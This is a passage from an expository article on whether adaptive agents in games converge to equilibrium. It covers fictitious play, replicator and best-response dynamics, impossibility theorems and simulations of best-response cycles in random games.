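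Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(Fᵢ(y) − Fᵢ(x)) ≤ 0

The two roads qualify because each driver who moves to A makes A slower and B faster. Rock-paper-scissors is a borderline case, where the sum is always zero. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the sum is negative for any two different states, and the game is strictly contractive.

Without a potential, the Lyapunov function has to come from the update rule. For best response, it is the gap G between the highest current payoff and the population's average payoff. At the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the previous section, paper earns 0.3 and the average is zero, so G = 0.3. Paper's payoff is the share of rock minus the share of scissors. As agents switch to paper, these two shares shrink in proportion to their size, and so does the difference between them:

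dG/dt = −G

G therefore falls to 0.11 after one unit of time and 0.04 after two. When another strategy becomes the best response, the same calculation applies to it. G can reach zero only if all three payoffs are equal, which requires equal shares, so the population spirals in towards that state. For pairwise comparison, a similar proof uses the squares of the gains agents could still make by switching.

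For the replicator equation, the proof measures how far the population is from the equilibrium x*:

H = Σᵢ xᵢ* log(xᵢ*/xᵢ)

In a strictly contractive game, H falls until the population reaches equilibrium, provided every strategy used in equilibrium has some users at the start. If the payoff is 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, H falls at a rate of 0.023 at the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the two payoffs are equal in size, H stays constant, so imitators move in a closed loop and get no closer to the centre. In 2015, Sandholm listed it as an open question whether imitation rules other than the replicator equation converge from every starting point in contractive games.

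Even when the shares follow a closed loop, their averages over time settle. The logarithm of each share changes at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff, because the average payoff is zero. After a full loop the logarithm returns to its starting value, so each strategy's payoff must average zero over the loop. Rock's payoff is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, so those two shares must have the same average. The same argument applies to the other two strategies, so all three shares have the same average, which must be one third because they sum to one.

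Fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games also settles only on average. The record of past actions follows the best-response dynamic, with time measured as the logarithm of the number of rounds. If we ignore the small overshoots at each switch, G shrinks to a tenth of its size when the number of rounds grows tenfold. But the players keep changing their actions, as they did in Garrido-Merchán's run of matching pennies.

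### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, actions can be ranked from low to high, and others' higher actions make one's own higher action more attractive. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011), in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, use an example in which pairs of agents contribute effort to a joint project. Each chooses a level from 0 to 19, and an agent who contributes x while the partner contributes y earns

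4xy − (x − 5)³

One more unit of effort adds 4y to the first term, so it is worth more when the partner contributes more.

If everyone starts at 19, the best response is 10. The best response to 10 is 9, to 9 is 8, and to 8 is 8 again. If everyone starts at 0, the best response is to stay there. The highest equilibrium is therefore 8 and the lowest is 0, and any others must lie between them.

The proof uses the fact that best responses never fall when others' actions rise. If everyone starts at the highest action, the first step cannot go up, so no later step can either. The sequence must stop because there is a lowest action. A sequence that starts from the lowest action rises in the same way, and a sequence from any other starting point stays between these two. If both end at the same equilibrium, every other sequence must end there too. In the contribution game they end at different equilibria,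 and a population whose average contribution is above 4.75 goes to 8, while one below 4.75 goes to 0.

For best response with inertia, this argument shows only that the population ends up between the highest and lowest equilibria. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved a stronger result for agents whose payoffs receive random shocks before each choice, as in logit. In strictly supermodular games, the state of such a population, not just its average, converges to a point near an equilibrium from almost every starting state. If one population starts with higher actions than another, it stays higher, which prevents cycling except from rare starting points.

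### Fictitious play when one player has two actions

Fictitious play also settles in some games that are neither zero-sum nor potential games. When two players have two actions each, the shares of past rounds in which they chose their first actions are the coordinates of a point in a square. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, build on Metrick and Polak's geometric analysis of this square. If neither player has an action that is always best, each player's best response changes when the other's share crosses a threshold. The two thresholds divide the square into four rectangles. Within each rectangle, each player keeps choosing the same action, so the point moves straight toward one corner.

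In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, the point usually ends up in one rectangle and approaches its corner, so both the actions and the averages settle. In matching pennies, the path towards each corner leads into the next rectangle, and the point spirals inward to the equilibrium.

Liang and colleagues use areas to show why the point can't go around a closed loop forever. Inside a rectangle, every point approaches the corner at a speed proportional to its distance from the corner, so any patch of points shrinks. The points inside a closed loop would have to keep filling the same area as they moved, so no such loop can exist. Berger extended the convergence result to games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number, provided each player has a unique best response to each of the opponent's actions. When both players have three actions, convergence can fail.

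Even when the averages converge to an equilibrium, the players may not earn its payoff. In Fudenberg and Levine's example, which meets the conditions of the theorem, the two players earn nothing because they always choose the same letter. Their records approach half A and half B, an equilibrium that would pay each of them an average of 0.5 per round if they randomised independently.

In all these results, players compare expected payoffs. Liang and colleagues let players take risk into account. One of their measures, conditional value-at-risk, is the average payoff over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth. Another is the expected payoff minus a penalty for outcomes below the mean. Suppose a risky action gives 1 if the opponent chooses left and 0 otherwise, while a safer one gives 0.22 if the opponent chooses left and 0.02 otherwise. If the penalty is five times the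 average squared shortfall below the mean, a player prefers the risky action only when the chance of left is between about 3 and 17 per cent or above 80 per cent. A player who maximised expected payoff would change preference only once as the chance of left rose.

These extra changes of preference divide the square into more rectangles, but the area argument still rules out loops. Liang and colleagues prove that the averages converge in every game with two players and two actions each, if each player's preference changes direction only finitely many times and neither player is indifferent when the opponent's action is certain. The averages converge to an equilibrium for players with these attitudes to risk, which may differ from the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

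Adding a single action can prevent convergence. Liang and colleagues construct a game in which one player has two actions and considers only the worst fifth of outcomes, while the other has three actions and maximises expected payoff. In the continuous-time version of fictitious play, the averages of past play can follow a closed path of eight straight segments, and each trip around it quadruples the length of the history. While the second player repeats one action, the first can change preference three times, which eventually leads the second to switch actions. The averages converge under mild conditions if the player with two actions maximises expected payoff, even if the other player does not.

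### Large anonymous groups

Fictitious play requires players to see what others do and to know their own payoffs for every action. In large computer networks, an agent may know only its own past actions and the payoffs it received. Kash and colleagues studied stage learning, a rule for such agents. Each agent divides time into stages and plays one main action throughout a stage, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it tries another action at random. At the end of the stage, it adopts the action with the highest average payoff. Stages last about 1/ε² rounds, so an agent that experiments less often still tries each action enough times to estimate its payoff.

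Kash and colleagues proved that, for small enough ε, nearly all agents in a very large group learn an approximate best response in every stage. If the best-response sequence reaches an equilibrium in four steps, the group reaches it in four stages, apart from a few mistakes and experiments. The number of stages does not grow with the number of agents, whereas the guarantees for many earlier learning methods worsened steeply as groups grew.

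Their simulations of the contribution game show that adding agents can improve learning, since one agent's experiments hardly affect what the others face in a large group. The agents experimented in 5 per cent of rounds, and a stage lasted 2,500 rounds, so each agent tried each alternative only about seven times per stage. With two agents, one agent's mistake changed the other's best response, and behaviour was chaotic. Ten agents learned successfully but still made frequent mistakes. A hundred agents quickly came close to the equilibrium at 8 and rarely made serious mistakes, and groups of up to 5,000 gave similar results.

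Convergence took about 10,000 rounds when each agent met one random partner per round. When payoffs depended on the average contribution of all the others, each agent got much more information per round, and stages could be ten times shorter.

The theorem applies only to large games in which payoffs depend on how many agents choose each action, not on who they are, and change gradually with those numbers. Kash and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong in other games. In the first, best responses move three agents through a sequence of actions one step at a time, but one mistake can send them all back to the start. With 40 actions, error-free best responses reach the end in at most 42 stages, while the stage learners needed 247 on average. In the second game, one action always has a payoff of 1, and the other has a payoff of 10 only if all the other agents choose the same action.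 The learners' occasional experiments prevent this agreement, so a thousand learners stay with the action that has a payoff of 1.

Stage learners also all switch at the same time, so the theorem requires that simultaneous best responses settle. They don't settle in the two-road game, even though it has a potential function.

*Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (Kara and Başar, 2025) reduces how much each agent has to track. In ordinary fictitious play, an agent keeps a separate record for every other player, but here it records only how many others chose each action. With five agents and three actions, this reduces an agent's payoff table from 243 entries to 45. With twenty agents, the table would shrink from about 3.5 billion entries to 630.

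An agent that keeps a separate record of each player's choices can miss correlations between them. Suppose two other players both choose A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. Each chooses A half the time, so an agent that treats their choices as independent expects both to choose A a quarter of the time. A record of how many players chose A in each round gives the correct figure of one half. The difference does not matter if the agent's payoff is a sum of separate interactions with each of the others, because both kinds of record imply that one of the two players chooses A on average.

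For anonymous games of this additive kind, Kara and Başar prove that the two versions produce the same actions in every round. The new version therefore converges wherever the old one does, including in zero-sum and potential games, and again the convergence is in the frequencies of actions. Whether this holds when payoffs are not additive remains open. Kara and Başar also let agents estimate unknown payoffs while they play. With a little random experimentation, the frequencies come close to equilibrium instead of reaching it exactly. In a simulated rock-paper-scissors game with four agents and noisy payoffs, agents learned faster by counting than by keeping separate records.

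### Patient learners who do not forecast others

An agent can plan its own experiments far ahead without expecting anyone else to adapt. Fudenberg and He (2026) study large populations of such agents in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*. Each agent meets new opponents every period, sees only what happens in its own encounters, and is eventually replaced by an inexperienced newcomer. It plans its experiments optimally and may accept a loss now to learn something useful for later, but it believes that its opponents' strategies are fixed.

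Patience matters here because impatient learners can get stuck with a wrong belief. In one of Fudenberg and He's examples, a trip on route A is delayed by one unit with a probability equal to the share of commuters on A, while route B always has a delay of one half. Newcomers initially believe that the chance of a delay on A is three quarters. Each commuter weights the next period by a factor β, which combines discounting with the chance of still commuting then. If β is below one third, nobody ever tries A, although it would have no delay if empty. As β approaches 1, newcomers try A, and the share of commuters on it approaches the equilibrium of one half.

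Fudenberg and He prove the general result for steady states, in which the mix of experiences in the population stays constant as individuals come and go. As agents become more patient and live longer, steady-state behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. Earlier proofs required lifetimes to grow faster than patience. Theirs does not, but it does restrict agents' initial beliefs. If agents think that an opponent's behaviour at one point in a game is strongly related to behaviour at another, they may wrongly conclude from what they see that an experiment elsewhere isn't worth trying, however patient they are.

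In a steady state, the agents are right to believe that others' behaviour is fixed, because the population's overall behaviour does not change. The theorem therefore identifies states in which patient learners can remain, but does not show that a population starting elsewhere will reach one. These agents differ from the stag hunters with perfect foresight, who abandon stag because they expect others to do so. A patient commuter, for example, tries route A to learn how long it takes, without predicting where traffic will move next.

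### Small steps, accurate feedback and a fixed game

The potential argument follows agents who move one at a time or in very small groups. On the two roads, suppose A is faster by d minutes and a share s of all drivers moves there at once. The potential then changes by

−ds + 20s²

so it falls only if s is less than d/20. With a gap of ten minutes, almost half of all drivers could move together and the potential would still fall. With a gap of one minute, the limit is one driver in twenty. This is why traffic in the first section kept fluctuating around the equilibrium when a tenth of the drivers reconsidered each morning. Fictitious play meets the requirement automatically, since each new round changes a long record less.

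Agents must also judge correctly which strategy gives the higher payoff. Random errors are often harmless, since logit learners still settle near equilibrium and stage learning still works when a small share of agents behave arbitrarily. Errors that many agents share are more dangerous. If every driver uses the same outdated travel times, the potential can rise even though each driver expected to save time.

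Finally, the payoffs must stay the same long enough for agents to reach equilibrium. If roadworks add four minutes to road B, the minimum of the potential moves from x = 0.75 to x = 0.85. With a tenth of drivers reconsidering each day, traffic takes five days to reach the new minimum, so it would rarely be in equilibrium if conditions changed every few days. Replacing participants matters less when the newcomers face the same payoffs. In a simulated market where agents paid one another for services, Kash and colleagues replaced a tenth of the agents after every stage with newcomers who started from random strategies, and this had almost no effect on convergence.

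## Theory: games in which adjustment never settles

In some games, agents never settle even when they take small steps, know their payoffs exactly and have payoff functions that never change. Some of these failures depend on the update rule, while others occur under every rule in a broad class.

### Shapley's cycle

Sandholm credits Lloyd Shapley with the first example of cycling under fictitious play, published in 1964. Two players each choose A, B or C. The first player earns 1 by matching the second. The second earns 1 by choosing the letter after the first player's, with A following C. Each cell shows the first player's payoff, then the second's:

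| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time and earn 1/3 per round.

Suppose both start with A. The second player's best response is B, the first then prefers B too, the second switches to C, and after six changes both are back at A. Under fictitious play, a player changes letter only when another letter becomes the most common in the opponent's record, which takes longer as the record grows. If players keep their letter when the record is tied, they stay in successive cells for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66 and 98 rounds. Each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before.

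In this game the runs grow in proportion to the record, so the shares of A, B and C in the first player's record each keep swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent. In matching pennies the runs also lengthen, but more slowly than the record, so the shares converge.

Together the players earn 1 in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 in equilibrium, because their cycle skips the three cells in which both earn nothing.

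### Loops and outward spirals

The replicator equation's closed loops in ordinary rock-paper-scissors are a different kind of cycle. The product of the three shares never changes, because the payoffs to the three strategies always add up to zero. If the shares start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their product stays at 0.03, and each share swings between about 0.18 and 0.52. A population that starts closer to equal shares follows a smaller loop.

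If a loss costs 2 and a win still pays 1, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

−1 + 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)

which is negative unless the three shares are equal. The population spirals outward, and nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors, for longer and longer periods. Sandholm shows that best response, pairwise comparison and logit with little noise also fail to converge in this version, although all three settle in the ordinary game. They approach cycles in which every strategy stays in use.

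With four or more strategies, the replicator equation can also produce chaos, in which paths from almost identical starting points move apart exponentially fast. In an example that Sandholm takes from earlier work, a population starts at (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25), very close to an equilibrium where all four strategies have equal shares. It circles the equilibrium on loops of varying size, and knowing its past path approximately is little help in predicting the next loop.

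### Large steps on two roads

Large steps can cause chaos even in a game with a potential function. Suppose that drivers on the two roads use multiplicative weights, so each day they multiply a road's weight by exp(−α × minutes). Road A takes 40(x − 0.75) minutes longer than B, so if today's share on A is x, tomorrow's is

x / (x + (1 − x) exp(40α(x − 0.75)))

*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) gives the condition for convergence in games of this form. If b is the equilibrium share and a is the number multiplying (x − b), traffic converges from any starting point where both roads are in use when a ≤ 2/(b(1 − b)). Here b is 0.75 and a is 40α, so α can be at most 0.267, which means each extra minute can reduce a road's weight by at most 23 per cent.

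At α = 0.3, the share of drivers on A eventually alternates between about 60 and 90 per cent. At α = 0.5, there is a three-day cycle with shares of 28.1, 99.98 and 96.9 per cent. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous rule for updating a single number has a cycle of length three, it has cycles of every length and infinitely many starting points from which the number never settles into any cycle. This is a common mathematical definition of chaos, though many other starting points may still lead to a cycle.

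In these games, the long-run average share on A always equals the equilibrium share, here 0.75, even if daily traffic is chaotic. Drivers gain little from this stable average. In the three-day cycle, each road takes 25 minutes on average, as in equilibrium, but the average trip takes 29.4 minutes because most drivers are on a road when it is crowded. A driver who always took the same road would save an average of 4.4 minutes a day. The regret guarantee for multiplicative weights does not rule out this loss, because it requires a small α.

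Metaxas and Sapsis add a shared belief about the risk of a rare accident on one road. Drivers update this belief gradually from a signal that rises with traffic on that road. In their numerical analysis, traffic can settle at the equilibrium if it starts nearby but end up in a regular or chaotic cycle if it starts elsewhere.

### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a large class, the uncoupled rules, reaches equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment can depend on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. All the myopic rules described so far are uncoupled.

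Their theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that vary smoothly with the current strategies. Convergence here also requires small deviations from equilibrium to shrink exponentially. No uncoupled rule of this kind guarantees convergence in every game, even within small families of games that each have a single equilibrium.

One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three players choose heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player independently chooses heads half the time.

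If player 3's payoff for a successful choice of heads rises from 1 to 1.083, player 1 must choose heads 52 per cent of the time to keep player 3 indifferent, while the others stay at one half. A rule that converges in this new game must leave player 1 at rest at that mix. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1's adjustment does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also be at rest at 52 per cent in the original game when the others are at one half. A small deviation by player 1 therefore has no direct effect on player 1's own adjustment, and the same is true of the other two players.

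Near equilibrium, deviations grow or shrink at three rates. Their sum equals the sum of the players' responses to their own deviations, which is zero. The equilibrium would be stable only if all three rates were negative, but negative rates cannot add up to zero, so it is not stable.

The proof depends only on what players know about each other. It does not assume that they are myopic, or even that they try to raise their payoffs. The result does not apply to zero-sum and potential games, because a player's own payoffs in those games reveal something about the other players' payoffs.

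In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. Under one such rule, a player repeats an action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and the action was a best response. Otherwise the player picks at random. In effect, the players search at random until they reach an equilibrium. With twenty players and two actions each, there are about a million combinations to search.

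Forecasting the opponent's next move does not guarantee convergence either. Foster and Young studied players who form a belief about the opponent's action in the current round and best-respond to it. The belief can be any function of past play, so it can include a forecast of how the opponent will adapt. Hart and Mas-Colell list Foster and Young's results among earlier impossibility theorems.

The difficulty appears in matching pennies if each player's payoffs include small random amounts that only that player knows. The probability that a player is exactly indifferent between heads and tails is then zero, because there are only countably many possible histories, and so countably many beliefs, while the payoffs come from a continuous range. Each player therefore chooses heads or tails with certainty in every round. One player loses each round, and that player must have thought the opponent's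 actual choice no more likely than about one half. So at least one player forecasts badly in every round, and the players never use the randomised equilibrium strategies.

### A loop of equilibria

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that, unlike Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, applies to players who know each other's payoffs. It covers every deterministic rule, in continuous or discrete time, under which players' next strategies depend continuously on their current ones and players stay at any Nash equilibrium they reach. Players following such a rule can use everyone's payoffs and forecast each other's responses, so the result applies to forward-looking players as well as myopic ones.

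The proof uses this game:

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First plays 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| First plays 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The pairs (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1) are Nash equilibria. Each differs from the next in one player's action, and that player can randomise between the two actions without leaving equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six sides.

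Milionis and colleagues count an adjustment rule as convergent only if some continuous quantity falls whenever the players are not in equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria. In this game, such a rule would gradually squeeze the set of all possible strategies into a thin ring around the loop. This is topologically impossible because the ring has a hole and the full set does not, just as a rubber disc cannot be pressed onto its rim without tearing.

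The strict definition excludes some rules under which every path ends at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues describe a disc whose rim consists of equilibria, while every point inside moves straight up. All paths reach the rim, but a tiny push at the bottom sends play across the disc to the top. The quantity would have to fall along the way and yet have the same value at both ends, which is impossible. The theorem therefore rules out convergence in the strict sense, but leaves open whether every path can end at some equilibrium.

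The loop also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost any small change would break. In an earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the obstacle remains for ε up to at least 0.09. For smaller ε, it also remains in every game with nearly the same payoffs, so it does not require exact ties.

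Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose describing a game by where a learning rule leads play instead of by its equilibria. They propose using the chain recurrent set, which contains every state to which play can return with arbitrarily small nudges. The set includes cycles as well as resting points.

### Steps that are too hard to compute

Almost all games have no coincidental ties, and in these games a simple rule converges even in the strict sense. Under this rule, all players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium. They must first find that equilibrium, and no known method does this quickly in every game. PPAD is the class of search problems that can be converted into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists generally believe that it contains problems outside P, the class of problems that an algorithm can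 solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask whether a convergent rule can have steps that are easy to compute in this sense, even if it needs an enormous number of them. The straight-line rule's steps are almost certainly not easy to compute. A single step reveals a line containing an equilibrium, and the paper gives a fast method for finding every equilibrium on a given line. If the steps were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too, and P would equal PPAD.

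They also construct a rule that leads different regions of the strategy space to different equilibria. If that rule's steps were easy to compute, NP would equal RP, which means that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Another theorem applies to any rule that converges by lowering some quantity, even if that quantity takes different values at connected equilibria. If both the steps and the quantity were easy to compute in every game, PPAD would equal CLS, a class it contains, which few researchers expect.

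Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule whose steps are easy to compute always leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. They also explain why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to work. Such a proof would compute a rule's steps at selected points and use them to find an equilibrium. But they show how to build a convergent rule whose steps at those points match tiny steps of Brown and von Neumann's rule. Anyone can compute those steps without knowing an equilibrium, so they provide no new information.

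### Mixed equilibria that learners can reach

Mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, are especially hard to reach. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) examines which of them players can reach by smoothed best response, the family of rules that includes logit.

The idea is easiest to see with two players and two actions each. Let u and v be small deviations of the players' probabilities from a mixed equilibrium. Apart from amounts that a player's own choice does not affect, the payoffs change by cuv for the first player and kuv for the second, where c and k are constants. If both follow the slope of their own payoff,

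du/dt = cv and dv/dt = ku

If c and k have the same sign, as in the stag hunt, deviations from the equilibrium generally grow, and both players could gain by moving away from it together. If the signs differ, as in matching pennies, play circles the equilibrium, and any joint deviation that helps one player hurts the other.

So and Ma extend this connection to any number of players and actions. They call an equilibrium uniformly stable if deviations neither grow nor shrink to first order, however the players scale and combine their adjustments towards higher payoffs. If this condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, no small joint change can benefit everyone, if we again ignore the part of each player's payoff that the player cannot affect.

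Under the same condition, players who start close enough and move a small fraction of the way towards their smoothed best response each round converge to a point near the equilibrium. With less noise they get closer, but they must take smaller steps. With suitable settings, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, at least some smoothed rules remain unstable however small the steps are. So and Ma suspect this is true of almost all smoothed rules but have not proved it.

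Shapley's equilibrium fails this test. If the first player always chose A and the second split evenly between A and B, each would earn 1/2 instead of 1/3, and even a small move in that direction benefits both. Under this result, players can still end up in bad equilibria where nobody randomises, which selfish learners can easily reach. The result also does not show that every player benefits when they leave a bad mixed equilibrium.

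### Low regret without convergence

Low-regret rules provide a guarantee even if play never settles. It uses a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution p over combinations of actions, such that no player would earn more on average by committing to one fixed action while the others continued as before:

Σₛ p(s)uᵢ(s) ≥ Σₛ p(s)uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and action a. Here s lists everyone's actions, s₋ᵢ lists the actions of everyone except i, and uᵢ is player i's payoff.

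If p records how often each combination has occurred, the right side minus the left is player i's average regret for not having always played a. So when every player's average regret falls to zero, p approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues point out that such guarantees about averages can hold even when day-to-day play is periodic or chaotic.

For example, suppose the six cells in the cycle of Shapley's game each occur a sixth of the time. Each player earns 1/2 on average but would earn only 1/3 by always playing the same letter, so this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players' choices are correlated, since they never land on the three cells where both earn nothing. Under fictitious play, the record of play never settles on one distribution, because the latest runs always make up most of it. It still approaches the set of coarse correlated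 equilibria, with each player's average payoff moving between about 0.41 and 0.59.

### Dominated strategies that stay in use

A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy has a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. Myopic agents can nevertheless keep using such a strategy forever. Sandholm describes an example based on rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss. It adds a twin of scissors that has the same wins and losses, but its payoff is always lower by d.

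Suppose that d is 0.1 and that 20 per cent of agents play rock, 60 per cent paper, 10 per cent scissors and 10 per cent the twin. Paper earns −0.2, scissors 0.2 and the twin 0.1. Under pairwise comparison, paper players switch to scissors at rate 0.4 and to the twin at rate 0.3, because both earn more than paper. The population keeps cycling, so paper repeatedly becomes common and the twin gains users again. The twin's share repeatedly returns to at least 10 per cent for d up to 0.31, and to at least 1 per cent for d up to 0.66.

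If the population converged to a Nash equilibrium, the dominated twin would disappear. Best response also eliminates it, and so does imitation from most starting points, though Sandholm regards the result for imitation as fragile. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that for every continuous rule meeting three conditions, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives forever. The conditions are that growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated, populations rest only at Nash equilibria, and agents take up unused best responses. Agents could avoid the dominated strategy by comparing its payoffs with those of the strategy that dominates it in all possible situations, but these rules use only current payoffs.

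Low regret does not rule out dominated strategies either. Suppose two players of this game always make the same choice, and that rock, paper and the twin each come up a third of the time. Each player averages −d/3, while a fixed choice of rock, paper or scissors would average −1/3. For d below 1, this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though each player would gain by choosing scissors instead of the twin.

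A correlated equilibrium excludes this case, because no player can gain by always replacing one action with another. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that uncoupled rules cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, but they cite several that converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

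## Simulation: how often adjustment settles in randomly drawn games

Theorists designed Shapley's game and the games behind the impossibility theorems so that adjustment would fail. To find out how common such failures are, researchers fill a payoff table with random numbers, keep it fixed while the players follow an update rule, and record whether the players settle. They repeat this with many tables to estimate the share of random games in which players settle. For simple rules, they can sometimes calculate this share exactly.

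Much of this work is about whether players reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, but many games have none. Suppose two players have n actions each and payoffs are drawn at random. A given pair of actions is a pure equilibrium if each action is the best response to the other, and the probability of this is 1/n². There are n² pairs, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average, but some games have several and others have none. In large games the share with none is close to 1/e, or 37 per cent. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that the same limit applies as the number of players grows.

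### Cycles of best responses

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a simple feature of a payoff table that predicts whether learning will settle. They start with two players who take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last action. In one of their examples, the players, Row and Column, have four actions each and these best responses:

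| Opponent's action | Row's best response | Column's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

If both start with action 1 and Column moves first, Column switches to 2, Row switches to 2, Column goes back to 1 and Row goes back to 1. They repeat these four steps forever. If both play 3, neither wants to change, so that pair is a pure equilibrium. The cycle measure is

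F = C / (C + E)

where C is the number of actions per player that belong to cycles and E is the number of pure equilibria. Here C is 2 and E is 1, so F = 2/3. The measure is a rough estimate of how often play ends in a cycle. In this game there are eight ways to start, since either player can respond first, to any of four actions. Five of them lead to the cycle, so the true share is 0.625.

Pangallo and colleagues then drew 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and ran six learning rules on each game from 100 random starting points. Two of the rules were fictitious play and the replicator equation. In the third, reinforcement learning, players repeat actions whose payoffs exceed their recent average. The fourth, experience-weighted attraction, is a form of logit choice that scores each action on past payoffs, with older payoffs gradually losing weight. The fifth is a noisier version of the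 fourth, in which players see the opponent's individual actions instead of the exact probabilities.

Under the sixth rule, level-k learning, each player assumes that the opponent follows experience-weighted attraction, predicts the opponent's next strategy on that basis, and responds to the prediction instead of to past behaviour.

For all six rules, the cycle measure predicted how often learning failed to settle, with a weighted R² above 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Players who anticipated their opponents also often failed to settle, mostly in the same games as those who used experience-weighted attraction without looking ahead. In smaller games, with five actions each, the anticipating players usually settled. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that anticipation helped these players avoid regular cycles and reach equilibria in which both players randomise.

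The R² describes averages over games with the same numbers and lengths of cycles, so it is less informative about any single game. Games that were difficult for one rule were often easier for another, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.85. One reason is that the measure ignores actions that are almost as good as the best response. In the four-action example, Column earns 16 from one action in the cycle and would earn 15 from another that leads to the equilibrium. A learner with a long memory or a little noise may choose the second and escape the cycle. Near-ties matter more when there are more actions, and with 50 actions per player the fit was weaker, though R² was still above 0.6 for most rules.

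The failure rates also depend on the settings. If players forget quickly or respond only weakly to payoffs, experience-weighted attraction settles in every game, but at nearly random choices that may be far from any Nash equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues chose settings that exclude this outcome.

### More actions and more conflict

When each player has 30 actions and payoffs are independent, 84 per cent of games have at least one best-response cycle. 48 per cent of all games have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium, and in those games whether play settles depends on where it starts. The cycle measure averages 0.70.

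Competition makes cycles more common. Pangallo and colleagues varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs from −1 (a zero-sum game) to 1 (coinciding interests). With 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of games have no best-response cycle. Potential games and supermodular games, in which theorists can prove convergence, are therefore a small minority of competitive games, even with only 10 actions per player.

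Larger games have longer cycles, but not many more of them. In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) calculated that when each player has n actions and payoffs are independent, a game has on average about 1/k cycles in which each player uses k actions, provided k is small compared with √n. The expected total, which includes pure equilibria as the shortest cycles, grows like half the natural logarithm of n, so multiplying the number of actions by 100 adds only about 2.3 cycles. The length of the longest cycle grows in proportion to √n. Long cycles involve more actions, so more starting points lead to them, while the average number of pure equilibria stays at one. Heinrich and colleagues found that when n is large, two players who take turns reach a pure equilibrium with a probability close to √(π/n), which is about 18 per cent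 for 100 actions and 6 per cent for 1,000.

In zero-sum games, Karelas and colleagues found about as many longer cycles as in games with independent payoffs, but hardly any pure equilibria. With ten actions each, only about one zero-sum game in 9,200 has one. Play therefore almost never settles when players best-respond to the last action, even though average play under fictitious play always does. When both players always receive the same payoff, longer cycles never occur, and a game with ten actions each has 5.3 pure equilibria on average.

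Even a little common interest can change whether adjustment settles in large games. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) studies games where, in each cell, the two players receive the same payoff with probability p and independent payoffs otherwise. For any p above zero, the probability that turn-taking players reach a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of actions grows.

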